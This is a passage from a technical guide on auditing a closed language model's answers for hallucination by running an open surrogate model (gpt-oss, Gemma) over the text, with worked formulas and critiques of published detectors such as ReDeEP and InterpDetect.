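The closest relative is usually an open model from the target's own developer. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and also has two variants for safety classification. OpenAI does not serve any of these in ChatGPT or its API, so none of them is the model a client pays for. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes several GPT-6 models but no newer open language model. Google's open family is Gemma 4, with models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Anthropic does not appear to have released an open model, so auditors of Claude have to use another developer's.

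The table compares the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models with the two gpt-oss models, using figures from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). MMMLU is a set of exam questions in many languages. Both developers tested their models with reasoning on, but a surrogate does not use reasoning when it reads a finished answer, so the scores are only a rough guide to its knowledge.

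| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed relatives with the same basic tokenizer | GPT-4o, o4-mini | GPT-4o, o4-mini | Gemini (2025) | Gemini (2025) |
| Training data ends | June 2024 | June 2024 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| MMMLU score | 75.7% | 81.3% | 67.4% | 88.4% |
| Size of weights | 12.8 GiB | 60.8 GiB | 4.6 GB | 64 GB |

If the utility published its 2023 emissions in March 2024, both model families may have been trained on newspaper coverage of them. Neither can have been trained on coverage of a figure from late 2025, but a newer closed model may have memorised that figure. This gap can help when the auditor is testing a claim about the text, because a surrogate that wasn't trained on the figure can get it only from the report. The auditor can get some idea of what a surrogate learned in training by asking it the question without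 the report.

A shared tokenizer makes it easier to compare the two models token by token, but the developers confirm the match only for the models in the table. GPT-6 or the latest Gemini may use a different tokenizer. Commercial APIs report billed token counts, so the auditor can send a few texts to the target and compare its counts with the open tokenizer's. How finely a tokenizer splits text also depends on the language. According to *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026), Gemma's tokenizer breaks Assamese into extremely small fragments, which makes the input longer and spreads each word over many vectors.

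Long reports are a reason to avoid very small surrogates. The gpt-oss models accept up to 131,072 tokens, but a model can accept a text without using all of it. Google DeepMind tested whether models could find the right one of eight similar items in a 128,000-token input. Gemma 4 31B scored 66.4 percent, and the smaller E2B scored 19.1 percent.

A surrogate's available tools may matter more than how recent it is. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands, which people can then inspect one by one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each autoencoder for a pretrained model has a counterpart for the corresponding chat model, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. In August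 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation still described the tools as covering Gemma 3. An auditor of Gemini may therefore have to choose between Gemma 4's newer knowledge and Gemma 3's autoencoders, unless they only want to train a probe, which doesn't require autoencoders.

Researchers who use a surrogate to read a closed model's answers have mostly chosen one that is convenient rather than one related to the closed model. Belikova, Polev and colleagues used Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to read answers from GPT-3.5-turbo in *Data-Efficient Meta-Models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs*. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-0.6B to read answers from GPT-4.1 mini in *InterpDetect*, and this took about 2 GB of graphics memory and 42 seconds per example. They argue that an answer based on retrieved documents should rely on those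 documents more than on memory, whichever model wrote it, so any model's internal signals can measure that reliance. But the signals measure how the surrogate processes the answer, so the argument supports only claims about the text. A small surrogate is a sensible start for such claims, especially as Singh and colleagues found that small and large surrogates differed little in accuracy.

### What "similar type" can mean

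If an audit plan calls for a surrogate "of a similar type" to a closed target, the auditor can document that the two models share a developer, a tokenizer and some training methods. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes training techniques informed by o3 and other internal models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes the family as built from the same technology as Gemini. Neither statement gives the closed model's layer count or training data. When gpt-oss came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was keeping the architecture, routing mechanisms and training data of its most advanced models secret.

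Models that perform similarly can differ greatly in size. In a June 2026 ranking based on blind human votes, which Google DeepMind reproduces, Gemma 4 31B came within seven points of DeepSeek V4 Pro Thinking, a model with about 50 times as many parameters. DeepSeek's model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, so it uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. An auditor could therefore call the two models similar in size by counting the parameters in use, or very different by counting all of them. The ranking gives no size for Claude Fable 5, the closed model at the top.

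In an audit file, describing the surrogate as "same developer, same basic tokenizer, older training data" is better than calling it a "similar type", because a reader can check the details. But these details don't show that the two models memorised the same emissions figure.

### Rebuilding the target's input

The surrogate should get the text that the target got, in the same order and with nothing added. Suppose the fund's software searched the annual report and passed six passages to the target, none of them from page 40. If the auditor gives the surrogate the whole report, the surrogate can find support for "18 percent" that the target never had. The fund therefore needs to log the exact passages, including where the software cut them off, not just the file name.

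Chat models also use a template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that marks who wrote each part of the conversation. Templates differ between developers, so the auditor puts the text of the target's conversation into the surrogate's template. In the gpt-oss format, the fund's instructions go in a developer message and the question in a user message. The format also divides the model's output into separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the answer shown to the user.

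The auditor can put the answer in the assistant's turn, so that the surrogate processes "18 percent" as if it were writing it. This is the closest match to what the target did. The auditor can also put the answer in the user's message and ask whether the report supports it, but then the surrogate acts as a judge, and its activations will partly reflect that task. For a pretrained model with no chat training, plain text is enough. Tan and colleagues used a short instruction, the context, the question and the word "Answer:", followed by the response. The auditor should use the same format for every example, or a probe may learn to recognise the template.

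The auditor cannot give the surrogate the target's hidden reasoning. The provider's summary is not the text that the target processed, and reasoning generated by the surrogate would add its own way of reaching the answer. Leaving the reasoning out is usually cleaner. OpenAI tells developers using gpt-oss to remove the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so for that model an answer without its reasoning is a normal input, at least in past turns.

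Before running anything, the auditor should write an inventory of what the target saw. For the fund it might look like this:

| Item | What the auditor has | What the surrogate gets |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own instructions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fund's system prompt | Full text for that date | Full text |
| Passages from the report | Log of six passages | The same six, in order |
| Charts and page images | The original PDF | Nothing, if the surrogate is text-only |
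| Earlier questions in the chat | Full text | Full text |
| Target's reasoning | A summary | Nothing |
| Answer | Full text | Full text |

Each "nothing" in the last column could make the two models process the answer differently. The row for images can decide which surrogate to use. If the emissions figure appears only in a bar chart, the gpt-oss models will have no support for it in their input, because they read only text. Gemma 4 accepts images, so it would be the better surrogate in that case.

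### One pass over the finished text

With the input ready, the auditor runs the surrogate over it once, by teacher forcing. A single pass is enough because of the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. If $s_{t,j}$ is the raw score that an attention head at position $t$ gives to position $j$, the weights are

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{k \le t} e^{s_{t,k}}} \;\text{ for } j \le t, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = 0 \;\text{ for } j > t$$

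Because only attention moves information between positions, the vector at position $t$ after the first layer depends only on tokens up to $t$. The second layer combines vectors with this property, so its output has it too, and the same holds for every later layer. Adding text after position $t$ therefore cannot change the vector there.

This is why an open model's states can be recovered after it has finished writing. When the model generated its 20th token, it had the prompt and 19 tokens of its own. When it reads the finished text, the mask gives the same position exactly the same tokens to work with. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, used this to collect hidden states from two Llama models. Each model first wrote a completion of $T$ tokens to a prompt of $P$ tokens, and then ran once over all $P+T$ tokens. Counting positions from zero and writing $H_i$ for the final-layer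 vector at position $i$, the states are

$$h_0 = H_{P-1}, \qquad h_t = H_{P-1+t} \quad (t = 1, \dots, T)$$

The starting point $h_0$ is the vector at the last token of the prompt, because the model picks its first new token from that vector. Each later token is likewise predicted from the vector at the position before it. To see what the surrogate predicted before "18" was in its input, an auditor can read the vector one position earlier. The vector at "18" shows how the surrogate processes the number once it is there.

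The recovery is exact, up to rounding, only if the weights and tokens are the same. Saving the answer as text and splitting it again can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated, so researchers should save the token IDs. Rounding can matter more in mixture-of-experts models. In gpt-oss-120b, a router sends each token to four of 128 experts in every layer. If two experts are nearly tied for fourth place, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks and noticeably change the vector.

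A surrogate's pass produces the vectors that the surrogate would have computed if it had picked every one of the target's tokens, and recovers nothing of the target's own run. On its own, the surrogate might have written "a fall of 18%" or a different number. The target's answer is therefore off-policy for the surrogate, and a probe trained on the surrogate's own answers may misread it.

The mask also makes input order matter. If the answer comes before the report, the answer's vectors cannot contain anything from the report, so a probe on them cannot detect whether page 40 supports the figure.

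### Matching tokens and storing vectors

Tokenizers can split the same text very differently. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) shows a piece of web code that takes 430 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 257 with its own. Matching two models' tokens by their order in the text would therefore compare unrelated words. Tokens can instead be matched by character position, which is the same for both models, and most tokenizer software can report where each token starts and ends.

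Two invented tokenizers, A and B, split the 26-character sentence "Emissions fell 18 percent." differently. Tokenizer A keeps two-digit numbers whole, while tokenizer B splits every number into digits, as Gemma's does.

| Characters | Text | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Emissions | Emissions | Em + issions |
| 9–14 | (space) fell | one token | one token |
| 14–15 | (space) | one token | one token |
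| 15–17 | 18 | 18 | 1 + 8 |
| 17–25 | (space) percent | one token | one token |
| 25–26 | . | one token | one token |

Each range includes the character at its first number and excludes the one at its last. To find the vectors for "18", the auditor takes every token that overlaps the range 15 to 17, which is the fourth token under A and the fifth and sixth under B. The same rule covers a token that crosses a boundary, such as a bracket joined to a number. The rule works only if both tokenizers get an identical string, so the auditor should use one saved copy of the text, including any odd spaces left over from the PDF, and never clean it separately for each model.

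The two vectors under B then have to become one. Belikova and colleagues tried three ways of pooling the vectors $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n$ of a response:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i, \qquad \mathbf{p}_{\text{max}} = \max(\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n), \qquad \mathbf{p}_{\text{last}} = \mathbf{h}_n$$

The maximum applies to each coordinate separately. For a number split across tokens, the last vector usually works best. At the "1", the surrogate has not yet reached the "8", so the vector there is the same for 18 percent as for 13 percent, and including it in the mean weakens the signal. For whole sentences, averaging is reasonable. Tan and colleagues store each sentence's boundaries as character positions and average one of their two scores over its tokens.

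If the target's API returns token probabilities, the auditor can use the same character ranges to align them with the surrogate's. The auditor should add the log-probabilities within each range instead of averaging them, because the probability of "18" is the probability of "1" times the probability of "8" after "1".

The most informative layer varies with the task and the model. For question answering, attention to the source best separated good answers from hallucinated ones at 67 to 86 percent of the model's depth in the five surrogates for which Singh and colleagues report the best layer. For summaries, the best layer was at 16 percent in LLaMA-3-8B and 64 percent in LLaMA-3-3B. The auditor should therefore use labelled examples to choose the layer for each surrogate and task, and keep separate examples for the final test.

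Storing every layer for the answer alone lets the auditor make this choice later and takes little space. In gpt-oss-120b, each token has 36 layers of 2,880 numbers, or about 207 kilobytes at two bytes per number. An answer of 40 tokens takes 8.3 megabytes, so 10,000 answers take 83 gigabytes. Also storing the vectors of a 30,000-token source with each answer would take about 62 terabytes. Anderson saved vectors in a two-byte format and converted them to four bytes for the analysis. Some models produce numbers too large for the common two-byte format (Google DeepMind added a scaling step to Gemma 4 for this reason), so the auditor should check the saved files for infinite values.

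If the audit uses attention, the surrogate's design also determines which layers are worth saving. In gpt-oss, every second layer limits each token to a window of 128 tokens. If page 40 is further back than that, "18" cannot attend to it in those layers, and an average over all layers would include zeros caused only by the window. In Gemma 4 31B, five out of every six layers have a limited window. The attention heads in gpt-oss can also assign part of their weight to no token, so the weights on the text may add up to less than one.

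When the source is too long for the surrogate, the retrieved passages are the best input, provided the target saw only those. If the target received the whole report, using a surrogate with a longer context is better than cutting the report. The auditor can also split the report into overlapping sections and run the surrogate on the question and answer with each one. This can find the section that supports the figure, but it may miss an answer that combines two distant pages. Cutting the source at a fixed length is the riskiest option. Singh and colleagues kept only the first 1,200 characters, less than a typical page, and attribute their detector's weaker results on longer documents to this.

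### Checking how unfamiliar the answer is

Before training any probe, the auditor should look at the probability that the surrogate gives to the target's words. The same forward pass provides it. For an answer of $n$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ after the input $x$, the average log-probability is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The surrogate would often have written the same words if the value is near zero, and rarely if it is very negative. The table below gives invented figures for the example sentence under tokenizer A, with and without the passage from page 40. Each cell gives the probability, with its natural logarithm in brackets.

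| Token | With page 40 | Without page 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 0.20 (−1.61) | 0.20 (−1.61) |
| fell | 0.50 (−0.69) | 0.50 (−0.69) |
| (space) | 0.90 (−0.11) | 0.90 (−0.11) |
| 18 | 0.60 (−0.51) | 0.02 (−3.91) |
| percent | 0.80 (−0.22) | 0.80 (−0.22) |
| . | 0.90 (−0.11) | 0.90 (−0.11) |
| Average | −0.54 | −1.11 |

The auditor needs a baseline for the averages, and can get one by having the surrogate answer the same questions, sampling at its normal probabilities, and scoring those answers the same way. If most of them fall between −0.2 and −1.0, the version with page 40 looks ordinary and the other version does not. The scores of individual tokens are more informative than the average because they show that the whole drop comes from "18". In a long answer, one surprising number would barely move the average.

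Averages per token are not comparable between surrogates with different tokenizers. If the sentence had the same total of −3.25 under tokenizer B, its average would be −0.41, because tokenizer B splits it into eight tokens instead of six. Dividing by the sentence's 26 characters gives −0.125 under both.

The check is good at finding mistakes in the set-up. If nearly every answer in the log scores far below the baseline, the auditor may have used the wrong template or lost the source passages. As a control, the auditor can pair each answer with another company's report. The surrogate should then assign lower probabilities to the figures. If it doesn't, it is probably not using the source.

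A low score for a single answer is harder to interpret, because the target may have invented the figure or may just write in a style that the surrogate does not use. Singh and colleagues include a closely related measure, perplexity ($e^{-\ell}$), among their signals of hallucination. An auditor who discards every low-scoring answer before testing a hallucination detector could therefore discard many of the hallucinations too.

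A high score does not show that the answer is true, because a surrogate can give a high probability to a common error. It also does not show that the surrogate's activations resemble the target's, because models with similar outputs can have different activations. In the fund example, a probability of 0.60 for "18" would mean that the figure is likely under the surrogate when page 40 is in its input. The target could have given "18" the same probability from its training alone, without using page 40.

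## Turning the surrogate's activations into a hallucination score

After one pass over an answer, the auditor has thousands of vectors and attention weights and must turn them into one number that ranks the answer against others. Most published surrogate-based detectors look for unfaithful answers, which contradict the source or add to it. Two of them start from a pair of scores that Sun, Zang and colleagues introduced in *ReDeEP* (2024) for a model reading its own answers. The idea is that a model answering from documents can draw on the documents, through its attention heads, or on its memory, through its feed-forward layers. Hallucination should be more likely when the model relies little on the documents and heavily on its memory.

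### Scoring the use of the source and the use of memory

The external context score measures the use of the source. In the version that surrogate studies have adopted, the researcher splits the source and the answer into short spans. For an answer span $r$ and an attention head $h$ in layer $l$, the method finds the source span $c^{*}$ that gets the most attention on average, then calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings $\mathbf{e}$ of the two spans:

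$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c} \bar{A}^{l,h}(r, c), \qquad E^{l,h}(r) = \frac{\mathbf{e}(r)\cdot\mathbf{e}(c^{*})}{\lVert\mathbf{e}(r)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}(c^{*})\rVert}$$

Suppose the answer "Emissions fell 18 percent" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the sentence on page 40 has (0.8, 0.6), and a sentence about board meetings has (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the inner product. A head that attends mostly to the sentence on page 40 scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while a head that attends mostly to the sentence about board meetings scores 0.6.

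The language model's attention only selects the source span. A separate text encoder called BGE produces the embeddings used to calculate the score, which limits how much the score can reveal about any model's internals. The score could also miss a wrong figure, because "Emissions fell 23 percent" is about the same topic as the sentence on page 40 and may have nearly the same embedding. Sun and colleagues also have a token-level version that doesn't use the encoder. It averages the last-layer vectors of the 10 percent of source tokens that get the most attention, and compares the result with the answer token's last-layer vector.

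The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step, from vector to token probabilities, to a vector from an earlier layer. Let $p$ be the probabilities read just before the feed-forward layer, $q$ the probabilities just after it, and $m$ their average. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$:

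$$P^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

With three possible tokens and invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Before the layer, $p$ | After the layer, $q$ | Average, $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 23 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The first divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.173 − 0.122 = 0.051. The second has the same value, so the score is 0.051. A layer that changed nothing would get 0, and the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

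Swapping $p$ and $q$ would leave the score unchanged. A layer that moves the prediction from the right figure to a wrong one therefore gets the same score as one that corrects the mistake. The score also doesn't show where the change came from. It measures memory only if feed-forward layers mainly supply stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are approximate.

They average the scores over the answer and combine them into a hallucination score:

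$$H = \alpha\sum_{l \in F} P^{l} \;-\; \beta\sum_{(l,h) \in A} E^{l,h}$$

Here $F$ is a small set of later feed-forward layers and $A$ is a small set of copying heads, which tend to pass on the content of the tokens they attend to. For Llama-2-7B, three heads, four layers, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$ were chosen using validation data. A higher score suggests hallucination more strongly. With one head and one layer from the examples above, the answer would score 0.051 − 0.6 × 0.96 = −0.525 if the head attended to page 40, and −0.309 if it attended to the board meetings.

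Sun and colleagues tested the scores on RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which people marked the hallucinations. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average external context score on faithful answers than on hallucinated ones. They also replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random values and multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of faithful answers more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did. This is causal evidence, but it concerns a model processing its own answers.

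Attention alone was a poor indicator of hallucination. GPT-4o judged that Llama-2-7B had attended to the relevant part of the source in 77.5 percent of the hallucinated cases checked. The memory score was also weak by itself. On Llama-2-7B's answers it reached an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the external context score and 0.75 for the two combined. RAGAS, which has a language model check each claim in an answer against the source, reached 0.73 without using activations. The combined score's lead over RAGAS was larger on Llama-2-13B's answers, at 0.82 against 0.75.

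### The case for letting another model read the answer

Tan et al. and Singh et al. apply these ideas to answers that the reading model did not write. They argue that faithfulness is a relation between an answer and its source, regardless of which model wrote the answer. Singh et al. also argue that any transformer reading a sentence that contradicts its source will show different attention patterns and stronger activity in its feed-forward layers.

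The argument about faithfulness is sound as long as the auditor has the source the target used. Experiments still need to test whether a surrogate's activations track faithfulness, because they may respond just as strongly to rare words, an unusual style or a long answer. Some of ReDeEP's reasoning also doesn't carry over to a surrogate. When a model writes a wrong figure, high scores in its own feed-forward layers might help explain the mistake because those layers helped produce it, but a surrogate's layers had no part in producing the answer.

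The name "parametric knowledge score" is misleading for the fund's auditor, because a score computed on a surrogate measures how much the surrogate's feed-forward layers change its predictions, not whether the target model produced the figure from memory.

### A small surrogate on answers to financial questions

Tan and colleagues used questions about the financial reports of S&P 500 companies, which makes their study the closest to the fund's case. They had Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-4.1 mini answer the questions, then used Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate to read both sets of answers. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, so every span got 448 external context scores, one per head, and 28 parametric knowledge scores, one per layer. Feature selection cut these 476 scores to 341. They then trained a support vector classifier on spans from the surrogate's own answers to predict whether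 a span was hallucinated. The detector flagged an answer if the classifier flagged any span in it.

Three measures describe the results on GPT-4.1 mini's answers. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, recall ($R$) is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. The paper reports only percentages, so the counts below are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce those percentages.

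| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Caught, of 83 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate | 62.90% | 93.98% | 75.36% | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 91.67% | 66.27% | 76.92% | 55 | 5 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4.1 | 75.29% | 77.11% | 76.19% | 64 | 21 |

The three F1 scores are almost equal, but the detectors suit different jobs. The surrogate missed only 5 hallucinated answers but raised 46 false alarms, while GPT-5 missed 28 and raised 5 false alarms. An auditor with staff to review every alarm might prefer the surrogate, whereas one who wants to block answers automatically would prefer GPT-5. When hallucinations are common, F1 also overstates the quality of a detector that flags many answers. Another tool in the comparison, TruLens, raised 83 false alarms by the same calculation, so the test set had at least 83 faithful answers, and flagging every answer would have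 given an F1 of up to 67 percent.

Much of the surrogate's over-flagging probably comes from the rule that flags a whole answer if any one of its spans is flagged. The classifier's precision and recall on validation spans imply that it wrongly flags about 15 percent of faithful spans. If those errors were independent, an answer with four faithful spans would have a 48 percent chance of getting at least one false flag. Requiring a higher score before flagging a span would reduce false flags but also lower recall.

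The labels behind all these figures came from LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported spans. Two language models then judged each answer, and Tan and colleagues kept it if at least one agreed with LettuceDetect. The surrogate's classifier therefore learned to reproduce LettuceDetect's output on examples from which this filter had removed many disputed cases. Some of GPT-5's 28 misses may be labelling errors, and Tan and colleagues suspect that their labels include false positives. More importantly, none of the labels depends on anything inside GPT-4.1 mini, so a perfect score would show only that the surrogate can predict what text-based judges decide, not how GPT-4.1 mini reached its answers.

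A published example also shows that the hallucination label has little to do with memory. A response about a division's operating income divides −2,161 by 10,327 and gives the result as −20.7 percent. LettuceDetect marked both the formula and the result as hallucinated. The correct result is −20.9 percent, so at least part of the problem is a calculation error. A contrast between source and memory does not obviously cover such errors, which are likely to be common in financial answers.

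When Tan and colleagues prompted Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether GPT-4.1 mini's answers were faithful, its F1 was only 44.83 percent. The classifier that read its activations was trained on thousands of labelled spans, while the prompted model was given none, so the low score doesn't establish that the activations contain information missing from the replies. A text classifier trained on the same spans would have been a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

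The surrogate detected hallucinations about as well in GPT-4.1 mini's answers as in its own, where its F1 was 74.68 percent. This fits the idea that the detector responds to the text and that the surrogate has no advantage on answers it wrote. The comparison is only suggestive because the two test sets contain different answers.

Anyone who reuses the external context score should check its direction first, because Tan and colleagues describe its correlations unclearly. They say that the score correlated negatively, for every head, with an inverted label that is higher for faithful answers. That would mean higher scores go with more hallucination, the opposite of their conclusion. But their comparison of averages shows higher scores for faithful answers in every head, and Sun and colleagues describe a negative correlation with the ordinary hallucination label for most heads. The correlation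 with the inverted label must therefore be positive. The slip does not affect the results, because a trained classifier learns the direction from its examples, but a fixed formula like $H$ would give wrong scores if it used the wrong direction.

ReDeEP also found that in Llama-2-7B, the heads whose scores best tracked hallucination tended to be copying heads. Tan and colleagues found no such relation in Qwen3-0.6B, so they used all its heads. If the pattern differs between two open models, an auditor has little reason to assume it holds in a closed one.

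### Eighteen signals from seven surrogates

Singh and colleagues tested the approach on a larger scale. Their eighteen signals include the lengths of residual-stream vectors, each head's attention to the source, how widely that attention spreads, the size of feed-forward outputs, and logit-lens readings at four depths. Some signals are based on individual answer tokens, such as the lowest attention from any answer token to the source. An ensemble of four classifiers combines the signals. The general version used 72,135 examples from five datasets, split into training, validation and test sets. A specialist version was trained on 10,563 examples from RAGTruth alone.

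The table shows how the detector performed with each of seven surrogates. It gives the best AUC on RAGTruth and the balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection kept out of training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers flagged and the share of faithful answers passed. The last row is MiniCheck-FT5, a text classifier that checks claims against a document.

| Detector | RAGTruth AUC | LLM-AggreFact balanced accuracy | Signals that reversed |
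|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.825 | 67.8% | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.819 | 68.7% | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.814 | 67.8% | 8 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.824 | 67.1% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 69.0% | 9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.819 | 68.6% | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.837 | 69.9% | 6 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | not reported | 75.0% | not applicable |

The RAGTruth scores are close together even though the largest surrogate has eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest. Singh and colleagues emphasize that the 3B LLaMA beat the 8B one, but the difference in AUC is only 0.005, and chance alone can move an AUC by about 0.01 on a test set of about 2,260 answers. These results suggest that size made little difference here, but they don't show that the smaller LLaMA is better.

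#### Does accuracy depend on who wrote the answer?

RAGTruth contains answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2, which should make it possible to test whether the detector's accuracy depends on the target model. If the detector worked because the surrogate's internals resembled the target's, a LLaMA surrogate should do better on Llama-2's answers than on GPT-4's. Equal accuracy on all six would suggest that the detector relies on something any capable model can extract from the text. Singh and colleagues' results seem at first to show this. With Gemma-2-9B as the surrogate, the AUCs for the six generators ranged from 0.814 to 0.849, and with Qwen2.5-7B from 0.821 to 0.849.

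But according to the paper's limitations section, the processed dataset had lost the record of which model wrote each answer, so the "per-generator" results use six synthetic groups of 377 answers. Together, these groups make up almost exactly the 15 percent of RAGTruth that the study held out for testing. The "GPT-4" figure therefore may not describe GPT-4's answers. Any arbitrary division of the test set would give similar AUCs, and with 377 answers per group, chance variation of about 0.02 would account for the differences. The original dataset does record which model wrote each answer, since Sun and colleagues selected Llama-2's answers from it, so a real per-generator test is possible.

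Without that test, the pooled AUC could be misleading, because a detector can do well on pooled answers just by recognising the author. Suppose a test set has 100 answers from model A, of which 10 are hallucinated, and 100 from model B, of which 50 are. A detector that ignores the source and gives every answer from B the higher score would have an AUC of 0.74:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{50}{60}\cdot\frac{90}{140} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{50}{60}\cdot\frac{50}{140} + \frac{10}{60}\cdot\frac{90}{140}\right) \approx 0.74$$

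The first term covers pairs with a hallucinated answer from B and a faithful one from A, which the detector always ranks correctly. The rest are ties, which count half. Within either model's answers, the detector would do no better than chance. Activations may well contain the cues such a detector needs, since RepreGuard uses an observer model's activations to detect machine-written text. An auditor with a single target would not benefit from recognising which model wrote an answer, so the relevant AUC is computed within that target's answers. The same problem arises with RAGTruth's three tasks if hallucinations are more common in some than in others.

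#### How much the activations contribute

Three of the eighteen signals don't come from the surrogate's internals. One is the score from the text classifier, HHEM-2.1. The other two are lexical: the length of the answer relative to the source, and the share of words the answer and source have in common. These three signals stay nearly the same whichever surrogate the auditor picks, which may help explain why all seven surrogates perform so similarly. The paper doesn't report how the detector performs without HHEM-2.1, or how HHEM-2.1 performs by itself on RAGTruth.

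Singh and colleagues report that attention to the source and the spread of attention account for over 88 percent of the importance in one of their classifiers, a random forest. The text classifier, HHEM-2.1, could still make a large individual contribution, because it is a single input, while each of those two signals has a separate value for every head in every layer. By the paper's formula for the number of features, the two signals supply 1,568 of the 1,647 inputs with Qwen2.5-7B, or 95 percent. For that surrogate, 88 percent of the importance would be slightly less than their share of the inputs.

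Singh and colleagues weighted the attention heads by how well each one separated faithful from hallucinated answers, which raised the AUC by 0.43 to 0.52 over a plain average. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the plain average must have scored 0.57 or less with every surrogate. If it scored 0.25, reversing its direction would have produced 0.75 without any weighting. An unknown part of the gain may therefore come from reversing the score's direction.

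Results on LLM-AggreFact better indicate how the detector would perform on an auditor's own documents. Between six and nine signals reversed direction, so values that had indicated hallucination in the earlier test now indicated faithfulness. The HHEM-2.1 score was among the signals that stayed stable. All seven surrogates trailed MiniCheck-FT5, by 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points. Singh and colleagues attribute this to training on sources cut at 1,200 characters, whereas those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000. Feed-forward activity, for example, may mean something different when the surrogate processes more text. The researchers expect that retraining with longer sources and more data would narrow the gap to between one and three points.

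This is the study's most important result for an auditor who wants to know whether a report supports an answer. It gives no reason to run a surrogate instead of a good text classifier. A different training set might change the ranking, but the auditor would have to show this on answers from the target model.

#### Whether surrogates beat ReDeEP

Singh and colleagues say that every surrogate beats ReDeEP on RAGTruth, by 7.4 to 10.3 points of AUC. The comparison isn't like for like, because Sun and colleagues evaluated ReDeEP separately on answers from three models, with each model reading its own answers. The table gives their results and the baseline that Singh and colleagues used. In Sun and colleagues' results, the token-level version is before the slash and the span-level version is after it.

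| Answers written and read by | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.733 / 0.746 | 0.699 / 0.719 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.818 / 0.824 | 0.749 / 0.759 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 / 0.729 | 0.713 / 0.695 |
| Baseline in Singh and colleagues | 0.733 / 0.746 | 0.713 / 0.695 |

The baseline combines Llama-2-7B's AUCs with Llama-3-8B's F1 scores and leaves out Llama-2-13B, for which ReDeEP did best. Against the stronger of the 13B results, the best surrogate's lead in AUC shrinks from ten points to about one, and the best surrogate F1, 0.717, is four points behind.

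Even with a corrected baseline, the comparison would be inconclusive because the test answers differ. Singh and colleagues pooled answers from six generators, which may have given their detector the advantage described above. Their detector also learned from thousands of labelled examples and used hundreds or thousands of inputs, whereas ReDeEP combines a few heads and layers with two coefficients. Their results show that a trained ensemble can perform well without access to the generator. To measure how much that access helps, researchers would have to give the same classifier the same answers and change only the model that processes them, as direct comparisons of self-probes and external probes do.

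### Using one closed generator and few labels

A simpler study avoids some of these complications. Belikova and colleagues took all their answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, so their detector could not gain from telling generators apart, and they did not add a text classifier's score to the surrogate's signals. In one version they pooled the hidden states over the answer and reduced them to 30 numbers. In another they used the lookback ratio, the share of attention from the answer that goes to the source $C$. For an answer $R$ in a full text of $T$ tokens, it is

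$$\mathrm{lookback}^{l,h} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{\sum_{c \in C} A^{l,h}[r,c]}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{l,h}[r,t]}$$

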